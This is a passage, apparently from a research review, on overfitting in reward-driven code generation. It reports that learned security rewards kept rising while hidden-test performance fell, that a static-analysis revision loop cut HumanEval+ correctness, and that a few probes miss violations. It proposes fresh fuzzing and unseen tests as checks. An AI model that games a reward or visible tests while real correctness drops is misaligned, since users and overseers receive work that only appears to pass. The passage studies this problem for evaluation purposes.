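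Hidden tests show that overfitting happens in practice. In Le and colleagues' training runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, the REAL and SecCodePRM rewards kept rising while performance on hidden tests fell. Kadam found that a static-analysis loop lowered correctness on HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, by up to 9.9 points, even though each revision had to pass the public tests. The drop didn't appear on recent contest problems, so it may be partly specific to that benchmark.

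FALCON did much better on hidden tests, and its revisions generally preserved or improved function. But the five to ten probes used in its loop can miss violations. When GPT-5.4 attacked its own CWEval programs, it found violations in 20% of them with one probe, 36% with five to ten and 40% with ten to twenty.

Neither Le and colleagues nor Sriram and colleagues fuzzed the finished programs with fresh inputs. The most direct check on overfitting in C and C++ would be to stop the revisions, start a new fuzzing run on an instrumented build, and run functional tests never shown to the model.
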